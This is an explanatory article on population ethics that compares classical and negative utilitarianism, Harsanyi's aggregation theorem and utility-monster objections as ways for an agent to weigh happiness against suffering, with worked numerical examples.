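# Minimising harm and maximising good as aims of an agent that tries to improve the world

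## The two aims and where they part

An agent that tries to improve the world can aim to reduce what is bad in it, to increase what is good in it, or both. The agent may be a donor, a charity, a government, or anything else that chooses between actions with other people's welfare in view. The two aims often lead to the same choice. A cure for a painful disease ends suffering and also lets people enjoy their lives. In other cases the aims lead to different choices. Money that would treat a few people in agony could instead make many comfortable people somewhat happier, and a growing population will contain more happy people and almost certainly more miserable ones. Moral philosophers have studied how to combine the two aims since at least the eighteenth century and still disagree.

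### An aim over outcomes

An agent's options are the acts it could perform, and the outcome of an option is the whole course of the world that would follow. Agents seldom know exactly what will follow from an act, so they have to weigh the possible outcomes by how probable each one is. For simplicity, each option in the examples below has one known outcome.

An agent with an aim over outcomes ranks them from better to worse and chooses the option whose outcome ranks highest. The ranking usually comes from an objective function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The philosopher Thornley describes the simplest such rule, which assigns a positive number to each good life, a negative number to each bad life and zero to each life that is neither, then adds the numbers.

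Greaves argues in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about populations of different sizes, that almost everyone needs such a ranking, not only consequentialists, who hold that the value of outcomes alone settles which acts are right. A person may believe in strict limits on what an agent may do for the sake of a good result, but those limits leave many choices open, and in those choices it still matters which result is better. Greaves notes that a few philosophers, including John Taurek and Philippa Foot, disagree even with this.

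These rankings depend on welfare, which is how well a life, or part of it, goes for the one who lives it. Justice or a shared culture may matter too, but Greaves points out that we can hold such things equal across outcomes and then ask what difference welfare makes.

Welfare can be positive or negative, so the scale needs a zero level, the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding for the person who lives it. In *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) define a neutral life as one that the person would judge exactly as good as a life without any experiences. They do not say that someone with a life above zero has gained by coming into existence, because in their view a person who does not exist has no interests and cannot gain or lose anything. Whether the world gets better when it contains more happy people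 is a separate, disputed question. They also insist on measuring welfare over whole lives. Measuring it one period at a time would have strange implications for ending lives, since a person in the middle of a bad month would count as a loss to the world until the month ended.

### Two totals

Let P stand for the total happiness in an outcome and N for the total suffering, with both written as positive numbers. If wᵢ is the welfare of person i, then

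P = Σ max(wᵢ, 0)  and  N = Σ max(−wᵢ, 0).

P is the total welfare of everyone above the zero level, and N is the total distance by which people fall below it. For example, three people at +6, +2 and −5 give P = 8 and N = 5.

An agent that only wants to increase happiness maximises P, while one that only wants to reduce suffering maximises −N. In general, no single option scores highest on both, so an instruction to "minimise harm and maximise good" is incomplete until someone adds a rule for cases where the two aims favour different options.

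Keeping two totals goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he told lawmakers to list the pleasures and pains an act would bring to one person and take the balance. He then told them to repeat this for everyone affected, add up the good balances and the bad balances separately, and compare the two sums.

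Bentham's method subtracts each person's pain from their pleasure before combining the results across people. Someone with 30 units of pleasure and 20 of pain therefore counts as +10, the same as someone with 10 units of pleasure and no pain. This doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the difference between happiness and suffering, but an agent that gives suffering extra weight may object strongly, because the final count no longer shows the 20 units of pain. The example below avoids the problem by assuming that each person's welfare stays steady, so that nobody at +10 has any suffering.

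### Suffering and caused harm

The word "harm" covers two things, and much confusion about minimising harm comes from failing to distinguish them. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) separates the state of a person who suffers a harm from the act of a person who harms someone else. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, one can ask what makes Bob's condition a harm and what makes it true that Ann harmed him. A person can suffer a harm without anyone having harmed them. Unruh mentions a patient born with a painful condition, who is badly off even if nobody caused it. She also describes a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug that slightly slows her decline. The patient is worse off after taking the drug than before, but it would be absurd to say that the doctor harmed her.

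From here on, "suffering" means negative welfare in an outcome, whoever or whatever caused it, and N measures it. "Caused harm" means the amount by which an agent's act leaves someone worse off than a stated baseline, the default act or outcome used for comparison.

An agent can reduce suffering by causing harm. For example, a train passenger sits across from a woman with a violent toothache, and the stranger asleep next to him has one painkiller in her bag for the headache she expects to wake up with. If he does nothing, the woman suffers 8 units and the stranger, who takes her tablet when she wakes, suffers none. If he gives the stranger's tablet to the woman, the woman suffers 1 unit and the stranger suffers 3, so total suffering is 4 instead of 8. But compared with doing nothing, he has caused 3 units of harm. He should take the tablet if "minimise harm" means minimising the total suffering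 in the carriage, and leave it if it means minimising the harm that he himself causes.

Conversely, an agent can cause harm without adding to N. In one of Unruh's cases, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She has lost something but is still very well off. If a colleague had slipped her the drug, he would have harmed her, and P would have fallen while N stayed the same.

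How much harm an act causes depends on the baseline used for comparison. In Unruh's example, Ann stops Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. Bob is much worse off than he would otherwise have been, but no worse off than he was the day before. Unruh takes the second comparison to be the relevant one for Bob's state and concludes that he has missed a benefit without suffering a harm, although she grants that Ann's conduct looks objectionable. Other philosophers prefer the first comparison, and anyone defining a formal measure of caused harm has to choose between them.

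Another difference is that all agents could share the aim of reducing suffering in the world, whereas a prohibition on causing harm gives each agent the separate aim of causing no harm itself. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* illustrates this with a case in which one person can prevent another from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person himself. Those who believe in an absolute prohibition on killing the innocent forbid him to do it, even though fewer people would die if he did.

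### Five options

The conflict between the aims is easier to see in an invented world of a hundred people. Ninety are at +10 and ten are at −10, and each level describes the whole of a person's remaining life. An agent can leave everything as it is, an option called Today, or do one of four other things.

| Option | What happens | People | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Nothing changes | 100 | 900 | 100 |
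| Relief | The ten sufferers rise from −10 to 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Boost | The ninety happy people rise from +10 to +13 | 100 | 1170 | 100 |
| Growth | Everyone stays as they are, and 50 new people at +10 and 5 at −10 join them | 155 | 1400 | 150 |
| Empty | Nobody is left alive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relief improves on Today whichever aim the agent starts from. It removes all the suffering without reducing anyone's happiness, so the agent doesn't have to weigh one against the other. But an agent that considered only P would be indifferent between the two, because the ten people stop exactly at zero. If Relief had raised them to +1, P would have risen too, to 910. An agent that wants people's lives to go better, wherever they are on the scale, has a clear reason to choose Relief over Today.

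The agreement ends when Relief, Boost and Growth are all available. Growth has the most total happiness (1400), followed by Boost (1170) and Relief (900). Relief has the least total suffering (0), followed by Boost (100) and Growth (150). The agent that wants the most happiness and the agent that wants the least suffering therefore disagree about every pair of these options.

The conflict between Relief and Boost is about who should get help. Both involve the same hundred people, and the agent must decide whether ten people's escape from misery matters more than a modest improvement for ninety who are already doing well. Growth raises a different problem because it makes no existing person better or worse off. All the extra happiness and suffering belong to people who would otherwise never live, and philosophers disagree about whether their happiness counts in Growth's favour.

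Empty is in the table because it has a zero in the last column, so an agent that looked only at N could not tell it apart from Relief. If the agent emptied the world by killing its inhabitants, N would not include the caused harm. Measured against Today, the agent would take 10 units of welfare from each of ninety people, 900 in all.

### One scale for everyone

The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that welfare comes in amounts, that happiness and suffering lie on one scale, and that a unit for one person equals a unit for another. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the commensurability of pleasures and pains the first and most fundamental assumption behind treating the greatest happiness as an end. He argued that unless pleasures and pains stand in definite ratios to each other, nobody can add them into a total and try to maximise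 it. Pain then has to count as a negative quantity of pleasure, and there must be a point of neutral feeling between them, which he named the "hedonistic zero".

Sidgwick allowed that the smallest amount of some pleasures might outweigh any amount of others, but he thought that people ordinarily assume otherwise when they reason about their own lives. One of the main disputes between the views discussed below is whether extreme suffering is similarly too great to measure on the same scale as lesser pains and pleasures.

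Sidgwick also rejected Epicurus's doctrine that the complete absence of pain is the highest possible pleasure. If the doctrine were true, the two aims would not conflict. An agent that removed all suffering would have nothing further to achieve, and an option like Boost could not exist, because the ninety would have no higher level to reach. Sidgwick replied that the doctrine contradicts common sense and common experience. In his own experience, the ordinary activities of a healthy life are a frequent source of moderate pleasure, well above neutral. The two aims conflict only if he is right that there is real good above neutral.

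The position of the zero matters more for some comparisons than for others. Suppose the true zero lies 9 units higher than the table assumes, so that people listed at +10 are really at +1 and those listed at −10 are really at −19. Relief still brings 10 units to each of ten people, and Boost still brings 3 units to each of ninety. But Growth's new people would add 50 units of happiness and 95 of suffering, rather than the 500 and 50 in the table. Greaves notes more generally that a theory that ranks populations by total welfare is not well defined until someone has chosen a zero.

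Comparing welfare between people carries a similar risk. Boost adds 270 units of welfare and Relief adds 100, if a unit represents the same amount of welfare for the happy as for the miserable. If each unit recorded for the ninety were worth only a third of a unit recorded for the ten, Boost would add the equivalent of 90 units, less than Relief. No instrument measures welfare well enough to rule out such an error, so the numbers only illustrate what each view implies once the facts about welfare are given.

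### Four ways to combine the aims

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight and choose the outcome with the highest P − N. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness, but they disagree about how much more, and some give happiness no weight at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that nearly all opponents of consequentialism think it worse to do harm than merely to allow it. Opponents of consequentialism can put the duty not to cause harm first and let the agent improve the world only within the limits of that duty. A fourth view keeps P and N separate and ranks one outcome above another only when it is better on one count and no worse on the other. This view ranks Relief above Today but doesn't rank Relief against Boost.

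## Giving happiness and suffering equal weight

Classical utilitarians tell an agent to choose the outcome with the highest P − N. Their exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, is therefore one. Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with equal amounts of the two cancelling out. This surplus is the same as the sum of everyone's welfare:

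P − N = Σ wᵢ.

In the invented world of a hundred people, Growth has the highest total, at 1250 units, followed by Boost with 1070, Relief with 900, Today with 800 and Empty with 0. Compared with Today, Relief adds 100 units, Boost adds 270 and Growth adds 450.

Sidgwick thought utilitarians should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as high as possible, even if the average falls. This reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population of people with excellent lives there is a better, much larger one in which people's lives are barely worth living.

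Empty comes last only because the lives in the other options add up to more than zero. Sidgwick assumed that real human lives also add up to more than zero. He knew that some thoughtful people denied this, and replied that the great majority act as if death were one of the worst evils. That is weaker evidence than he supposed, since people might fear death whatever the balance of happiness and suffering in their lives.

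### The argument from prudence

Bentham said his method described what people already do when they see their own interests clearly. His example in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* is an estate in land, which people value by counting together the pleasures it lets them enjoy and the pains it lets them avoid.

People also accept pain for the sake of pleasure. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), mentions going to the gym, working hard to afford nicer food and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Such choices can make a person's life go better, according to all the common theories of welfare. Ord then imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, which would leave each person 5 units better off. An agent that counted suffering three times as heavily as happiness would score this as a loss of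 5 per person and would have to prevent it, although everyone wants it and would gain from it.

The example is a strong reason to weigh happiness and suffering as the person experiencing them would, at least when the amounts are modest. It is weaker evidence about extremes, because someone's willingness to sprint for a bus doesn't show that enough evenings at the theatre would make up for torture.

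Classical utilitarians add impartiality to extend the weighing of happiness and suffering from one life to many. Sidgwick quotes Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one". He thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, including animals, and denied that the value of people's happiness depends on when they live. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for everyone means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, much as a prudent person gives equal weight to their own present and future interests.

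Impartiality between people does not determine how much suffering should count relative to happiness. A negative utilitarian can also be impartial, by giving the same extra weight to each person's suffering. Classical utilitarians need the argument from prudence to establish how goods and bads compare within one life, and impartiality to extend that comparison across lives.

### Harsanyi's theorem

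Neither argument explains why an agent should add up different people's welfare rather than combine it in some other way. Greaves remarks in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gives no justification for adding. The economist Harsanyi (1955) offered one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, when many economists had given up the idea of social welfare as a sum.

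Harsanyi's argument concerns prospects, which assign probabilities to outcomes. It relies on expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. According to this theory, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a prospect is better exactly when its average utility is higher, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the premises as claims about what is good for people and what is good overall:

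- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory.
- The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall follows it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this principle ex-ante Pareto.

These premises imply that overall value is a sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is the probability of getting a banana, rather than a coconut, at which the gamble is exactly as good for her as getting an apple for certain. Suppose this is 0.6, and Bob's utility for a strawberry, measured in the same way, is 0.8. Overall value runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when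 both get bananas. Suppose it is 0.5 when one gets a banana and the other gets a coconut, whoever gets the banana.

Together and Apart are two coin tosses. In Together, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives each of them a coconut. In Apart, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Together and Apart are therefore equally good for each of them, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

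The value of Apart is easy to find. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's fruit matters, and her apple is worth 0.6 of the 0.5 that a banana for her would be worth, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average of the two is 0.35. Together must have the same value, and since half of its probability goes to an outcome worth 0, the outcome in which both get the fruit they like must be worth 0.7. That is 0.3 plus 0.4. In general,

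V = Σ kᵢuᵢ,

where V is overall value, uᵢ is the utility of person i, and kᵢ is a fixed positive weight for that person.

The premises do not determine the weights, and Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk settle the weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This principle requires that levels of welfare be comparable between people. Greaves notes that the theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it applies to the choice between Relief and Boost but not to Growth or Empty.

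### From utility to welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent how good different gambles are for someone, not amounts of welfare, and may rise more slowly than welfare does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on this point. If utility were the square root of welfare, two people with welfare of 5 each would have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 would have about 3.2, even though total welfare is 10 in both cases. An agent that maximised total utility would then be a prioritarian, who gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

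Sen's objection matters a great deal for the weight of suffering, because Harsanyi's premises allow a unit of suffering to lower a person's utility more than a unit of happiness raises it. If it lowered utility three times as much, Relief would add 300 units of utility and Boost 270, so Relief would be better. The premises do rule out using one weight for society and another for the individual. Anyone who accepts them and counts suffering triple when comparing people must also think it best for each person to count it triple in gambles with their own life. Only a view on which no amount of happiness could outweigh some suffering would violate the axioms themselves, specifically the continuity axiom.

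Harsanyi based another theorem on a rational observer who does not know his place in society and has an equal chance of being anyone. In Boost, the observer has a 90% chance of +13 and a 10% chance of −10, an average of 10.7. In Relief, he has a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of 0, an average of 9. He prefers Boost if he cares only about average welfare, but may well prefer Relief if he is cautious about ending up in misery. The political philosopher John Rawls later argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the option whose worst-off member does best, which here is also Relief.

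To reach classical utilitarianism, Harsanyi also needs the premise that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it offers more welfare on average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this Bernoulli's Hypothesis. It implies that an even chance of doubling one's welfare or losing it all is as good as keeping what one has, which they report the philosopher John Broome finds implausible at first sight. They suggest defending it indirectly, since Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and if there must be a single attitude, neutrality seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution.

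Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, saying that one difference in well-being was twice another had no settled meaning, so Harsanyi was free to give it one by using gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with a box said to be "twice the size" of another. Until someone chooses a measure, this could mean that its sides are twice as long or that it holds twice as much.

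If Greaves is right, equal weight is much easier to defend but commits the agent to less. Suppose a guaranteed life at 0 is better for someone than an even gamble between lives recorded as +10 and −10. On Harsanyi's measure, the bad life must actually be below −10. Any extra importance that suffering has in people's own gambles is then already included in the numbers, and equal weighting neither increases nor reduces it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) observe that economists who already rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it further.

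Other critics reject the premises. The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* argues that each premise looks harmless alone but that together they amount to a very demanding assumption, that the value of an average of two outcomes equals the average of their values. Under that assumption, one person's welfare cannot affect how much another's matters. One premise that someone might reject is ex-ante Pareto. In the case called Together, Ann and Bob always do well or badly at the same time, while in Apart one always does better than the other. Anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a reason to prefer Together, and so to reject ex-ante Pareto, as Greaves acknowledges. Defenders of the principle reply that what is good overall should depend only on what is good for individuals, and that neither case is better than the other for Ann or for Bob.

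### Relief first, in practice

Classical utilitarians rank Boost above Relief, but most would spend a real budget on something more like Relief. Ord uses "weak practically-negative utilitarianism" for the view that happiness and suffering matter equally but that, in many common cases, an agent does more good by relieving suffering. He thinks almost all classical utilitarians would accept it.

Their reason is cost. Suppose Relief costs £1 million and Boost costs £5 million. Relief then adds 100 units of welfare per million pounds, and Boost adds 54. An agent with £5 million should start with Relief if it can spend the remaining £4 million at a roughly similar rate, even though Boost would be better if both were free.

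Relieving suffering is often cheaper than increasing happiness because extra resources tend to do less for people who already have plenty, while those in misery have more room to improve. Ord offers no figures, and the claim will be truer of some kinds of suffering than others. Curing a common disease may cost very little, but a rare chronic pain may have no treatment. A classical utilitarian who couldn't treat the pain but could cheaply make many people happier would do that instead, without any change of principle, though a negative utilitarian might not.

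Ord distinguishes this position from a stronger one, held by people who keep the classical formula but disagree with Sidgwick about the facts, believing that suffering outweighs happiness in most or all human lives. Ord rejects their view, and the argument from cost does not support it.

### One person's joy and another's pain

In the choice between Relief and Boost, classical utilitarians would leave ten people at −10, with nothing in return, so that ninety others can rise from +10 to +13. Rawls complained that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In his view, utilitarians take a principle that suits one person's choices and apply it to society as if society were one large person. A visit to the dentist makes sense because the patient who bears the pain also avoids a worse toothache later. This justification disappears when one person bears the pain and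 another gets the benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that a person harmed for others' benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that the people who would benefit are also separate individuals, each with only one life. If the agent chooses Relief, the ninety each miss out on a gain of 3 units, and nobody compensates them either. The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that a rule against all uncompensated costs would also forbid taxing the rich to help the poor. This reply works well against a demand for compensation alone, but Nozick was writing about using a person for the benefit of others. Boost does not use the ten or leave them worse off than Today, so his complaint has more force against causing harm than against failing to relieve suffering.

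Critics also object that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers for welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that her attitude is wrong, but they deny that utilitarians must share it. A utilitarian in her position can value each victim's welfare separately, feel torn, and regret the loss of the one she does not save, while judging the two options equally good.

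The objection is harder to answer when many small pleasures compete with one severe pain. In a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most people think the station should rescue Jones however many are watching. If each viewer would lose 1 unit of enjoyment and Jones would suffer 10,000 units of pain, classical utilitarians must conclude that the station should leave him there once the audience passes 10,000.

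Defenders of adding reply that refusing to add leads to worse results in other cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered the principle that an agent should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute. He imagined a community of just over a million people and applied the principle once for each of them, so that everyone gained a year. This would leave everyone worse off than if the agent had given a minute to everyone else each time, because each person would then have gained over a million minutes, or about two years.

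Parfit's argument makes it very hard to dismiss small benefits just because they are small. But it compares only gains in length of life, and everyone in it ends up with a gain of that kind. In Jones's case, the viewers' enjoyment does nothing to relieve his pain. Someone could accept Parfit's conclusion about extra minutes of life and still doubt that pleasures spread over millions of people can make up for another person's agony.

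Parfit suggested that Jones has a stronger claim because he is much worse off than the viewers. Chappell and Meissner note that giving any finite amount of priority to the worse off only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his claim. They cite evidence that people's intuitions barely distinguish a million from a billion, and conclude that the remaining discomfort is unreliable. This weakens the intuition about Jones but does not show that it is false.

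### The utility monster and its reverse

Nozick raised a related objection with the "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If a meal gives an ordinary person 1 unit of welfare and the monster 100, with no limit on how much the monster can enjoy, an agent maximising P − N would give it every meal and let everyone else starve. Replacing humanity with happier beings would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

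Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster, because its life would have to be millions of times better than the best human lives. Chappell suggests in *Negative Utility Monsters* that happiness within a life may have an upper limit, and that prolonging the monster's life would not overcome this limit. Most people would refuse to swap a guaranteed fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more good years and instant death. Chappell infers that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty, perhaps because a normal lifespan is long enough to complete the projects that matter most. Sen's objection to Harsanyi suggests another explanation for the refusal, which is that the later years are worth just as much but people are right to be cautious with their lives.

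A limit on happiness would also affect what follows from Harsanyi's theorem. In an online comment on an argument for utility monsters, the philosopher Nebel points out that Harsanyi's premises do not imply that such monsters are possible without a further assumption, for example that utilities have no upper bound.

Chappell then reverses the case. His negative utility monster cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. An agent has some unowned resources, and any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. To maximise total welfare, the agent should give everything to the monster, and Chappell finds this very plausible. One individual's interests can outweigh everyone else's combined, so Nozick's case cannot be objectionable simply because it puts one individual's interests above those of many.

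The verdict is harder to accept if the agent has to take resources that people already hold, even when taking them would kill those people. Chappell grants that it is then much less obvious that everyone should sacrifice themselves, but he still thinks the utilitarian answer is defensible. He suspects that critics are favouring those who happen to start with the resources. Many people will instead see a difference between killing and sharing out unowned goods, and that difference may explain some of the force of the original utility monster example.

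If feeding the happy monster is wrong and relieving the suffering one is right, a natural explanation is that suffering matters more than happiness. Chappell offers two others. People may fail to imagine unlimited happiness and instead picture a contented creature becoming slightly more content, in which case their refusal to feed it agrees with the classical formula. Or they may give priority to whoever is worst off, which would favour helping the suffering monster but not the happy one.

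Ord proposes a test that helps separate priority for the worst off from priority for suffering. An agent can either spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. If suffering itself has extra weight, the fortunate person has the stronger claim. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person, or is even unsure, is responding partly to how badly a life is going overall. Both monsters differ from ordinary people in overall welfare as well as in the kind of benefit they receive, so Chappell's comparison cannot show that suffering as such deserves the extra weight.

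Chappell cites the philosopher Theron Pummer for the worry that priority for the worst off could create its own monster, an individual so far below everyone else that the slightest relief for them might justify great harm to all the others. Some people also want to spread benefits widely even when one person is both worst off and easiest to help. In a case Chappell discusses, the monster is at −220 and nine others are at −200, and each of ten resources would relieve either 2 units of suffering for the monster or 1 unit for someone else. Giving all ten to the monster relieves 20 units and brings everyone to −200. Sharing them equally relieves 11 units and leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell sees no fairness in treating people identically when their needs differ, but he allows that others may reasonably disagree.

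Chappell follows Parfit in thinking that the badness of suffering, however long it lasts, has no limit comparable to the one proposed for happiness. If happiness has such a limit and suffering does not, a single life could contain more suffering than any single life could contain happiness, even at an exchange rate of one. It would take many good lives to balance one such life, and classical utilitarians hold that enough good lives would balance it.

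## Giving suffering more weight than happiness

Like classical utilitarians, negative utilitarians rank outcomes by the welfare in them and tell the agent to choose the best. The two groups disagree only about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Some negative utilitarians say three or ten units of happiness are enough for one unit of suffering, and others think no amount is enough.

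### Popper's footnote

The modern debate goes back to a footnote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), where the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help". He saw no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He rejected Sidgwick's assumption that pain is a negative quantity of pleasure, and denied that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain. A passage reproduced on the web page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* shows that he thought the point "not one for rational argument".

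Popper argued that governments should fight misery and leave happiness largely to private initiative. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he feared that rulers who set out to make people happy would impose their own values and excuse present misery by promising happiness to a later generation. He also thought that people agree more easily about evils such as poverty, unemployment and disease than about what would make them happy. A classical utilitarian could accept these arguments, because they concern how governments fail and don't depend on happiness mattering less than suffering.

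Ord therefore reads Popper as offering one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Magnus Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (2022). He points out that Popper listed the three principles in a different note and called the fight against suffering a duty. Vinding seems right that Popper held the asymmetry as a general moral belief. But Vinding and Ord agree that Popper was not a utilitarian, and Popper never made the reduction of suffering the only test of right action.

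R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), gave that name to the view that we should aim only to minimise suffering. He objected that it would oblige a ruler to destroy humanity painlessly, an objection discussed in a later section.

Ord claimed that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replied with a list of academics who had endorsed it or a similar view. J. W. N. Watkins described himself as a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist said they belonged to the negative utilitarian family. Jamie Mayerfeld defended extra weight for suffering in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). The concern with suffering is much older. Knutsson and Vinding mention the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Shantideva, who urged people to "dispel the pains of all".

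Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that people underrate suffering when they think about value in the abstract. He suspects that most would at least sympathise with giving priority to extreme suffering if they confronted real cases of it. Like Popper, he appeals to intuition, and his argument supports giving priority to the worst suffering more clearly than it supports giving extra weight to all suffering, however mild.

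### Three formulas

In its absolute form, negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight. An agent ranks outcomes by

V = −N

and values happiness only as a means of preventing suffering.

In the lexical form of this view, the agent ranks outcomes first by how little suffering they contain (−N) and uses happiness (P) only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Happiness still has value of its own, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering.

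In its weighted form, the agent ranks outcomes by

V = P − wN,  with w greater than 1.

Here w is the exchange rate, while wᵢ is still the welfare of person i. Setting w to 1 gives the classical formula. Ord allows that the weight might also vary with the amount of suffering. A later section covers a fourth form, the threshold view, on which happiness can outweigh mild suffering but not the worst suffering.

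In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different Versions of Negative Utilitarianism"), Fricke (2002) describes three views of what an agent should do once it has reduced suffering as far as it can. In the lexical form, the agent has a duty to increase happiness. In a second form, increasing happiness is praiseworthy but not required. In the absolute form, happiness is morally neutral. Fricke notes that the last two suit people who think classical utilitarians ask too much, because these views require nothing more of an agent that has dealt with suffering. The lexical form suits people who don't mind a demanding morality but object to making one person suffer so that another can be happier.

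In the invented world of a hundred people, an agent using the absolute formula ranks Relief and Empty joint first because neither contains any suffering. Today and Boost tie at 100 units of suffering, and Growth comes last with 150. The lexical agent breaks the ties by happiness, which gives the order Relief, Empty, Boost, Today, Growth. It still ranks Empty, which has no people, above a world in which ninety people flourish and ten are miserable.

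The weighted formula gives different results as w rises:

| Option | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 600 | 400 | −100 |
| Relief | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Boost | 1070 | 870 | 670 | 170 |
| Growth | 1250 | 950 | 650 | −100 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relief stays at 900 because nobody suffers in it. Growth is worth 1400 − 150w, which equals 900 when w is about 3.33, so Growth ranks first below that weight and Relief above it. Boost never ranks first, but if Growth were unavailable, the agent would choose Boost when w was below 2.7. A fairly modest weight is therefore enough for the agent to help the ten miserable people instead of the ninety happy ones.

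An empty world becomes attractive only at a much larger weight. Today is worth 900 − 100w, so it falls below Empty once w passes 9. The threshold is 9 because the world has nine people at +10 for each person at −10. Growth falls below Empty at about 9.33 and Boost at 11.7. Above 11.7, the weighted agent ranks the five options exactly as the lexical agent does. A large enough increase in happiness could still change the weighted agent's ranking, whereas the lexical agent would ignore it.

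Everyone in this example has steady welfare, so it makes no difference whether N includes all suffering or only the shortfall in lives that are bad overall. It makes a large difference in real lives, which mix happiness and suffering, and several of the arguments below depend on this distinction.

### Priority for people who are badly off

Knutsson notes that the weighted form resembles prioritarianism. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by

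V = Σ g(wᵢ),

where g rises with welfare but rises more slowly the higher welfare already is. An extra unit for someone at −10 adds more to the total than an extra unit for someone at +10.

Prioritarians and negative utilitarians would both tend to prefer Relief to Boost, but for different reasons. Suppose instead that nobody suffers, and that the agent can raise ten people from +1 to +4 or ten others from +10 to +13. Negative utilitarians of all three kinds are indifferent, because both options result in the same total happiness and no suffering. A prioritarian would help the people at +1, because they are worse off.

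Prioritarianism and negative utilitarianism also disagree about suffering within a good life. In Ord's test, a prioritarian helps the wretched person, while a negative utilitarian who gives extra weight to all suffering has a reason to help the fortunate one.

Knutsson suggests that giving suffering extra weight may have wide appeal, and says a philosophy professor told him that "everyone" is a prioritarian nowadays. But support for prioritarianism would not show that people give suffering extra weight, since many prioritarians may care about how badly someone's life is going and have no special view about pain.

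### Happiness and pinpricks

Ord's first argument is against the absolute form. He imagines a utopia with no suffering, where something threatens to destroy almost all the happiness. People would be left with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an example he takes from Parfit. Nobody would suffer in either case, so an agent that cares only about suffering has no reason to prevent the loss. Ord calls this indifference callous, because everyone's life would be far worse.

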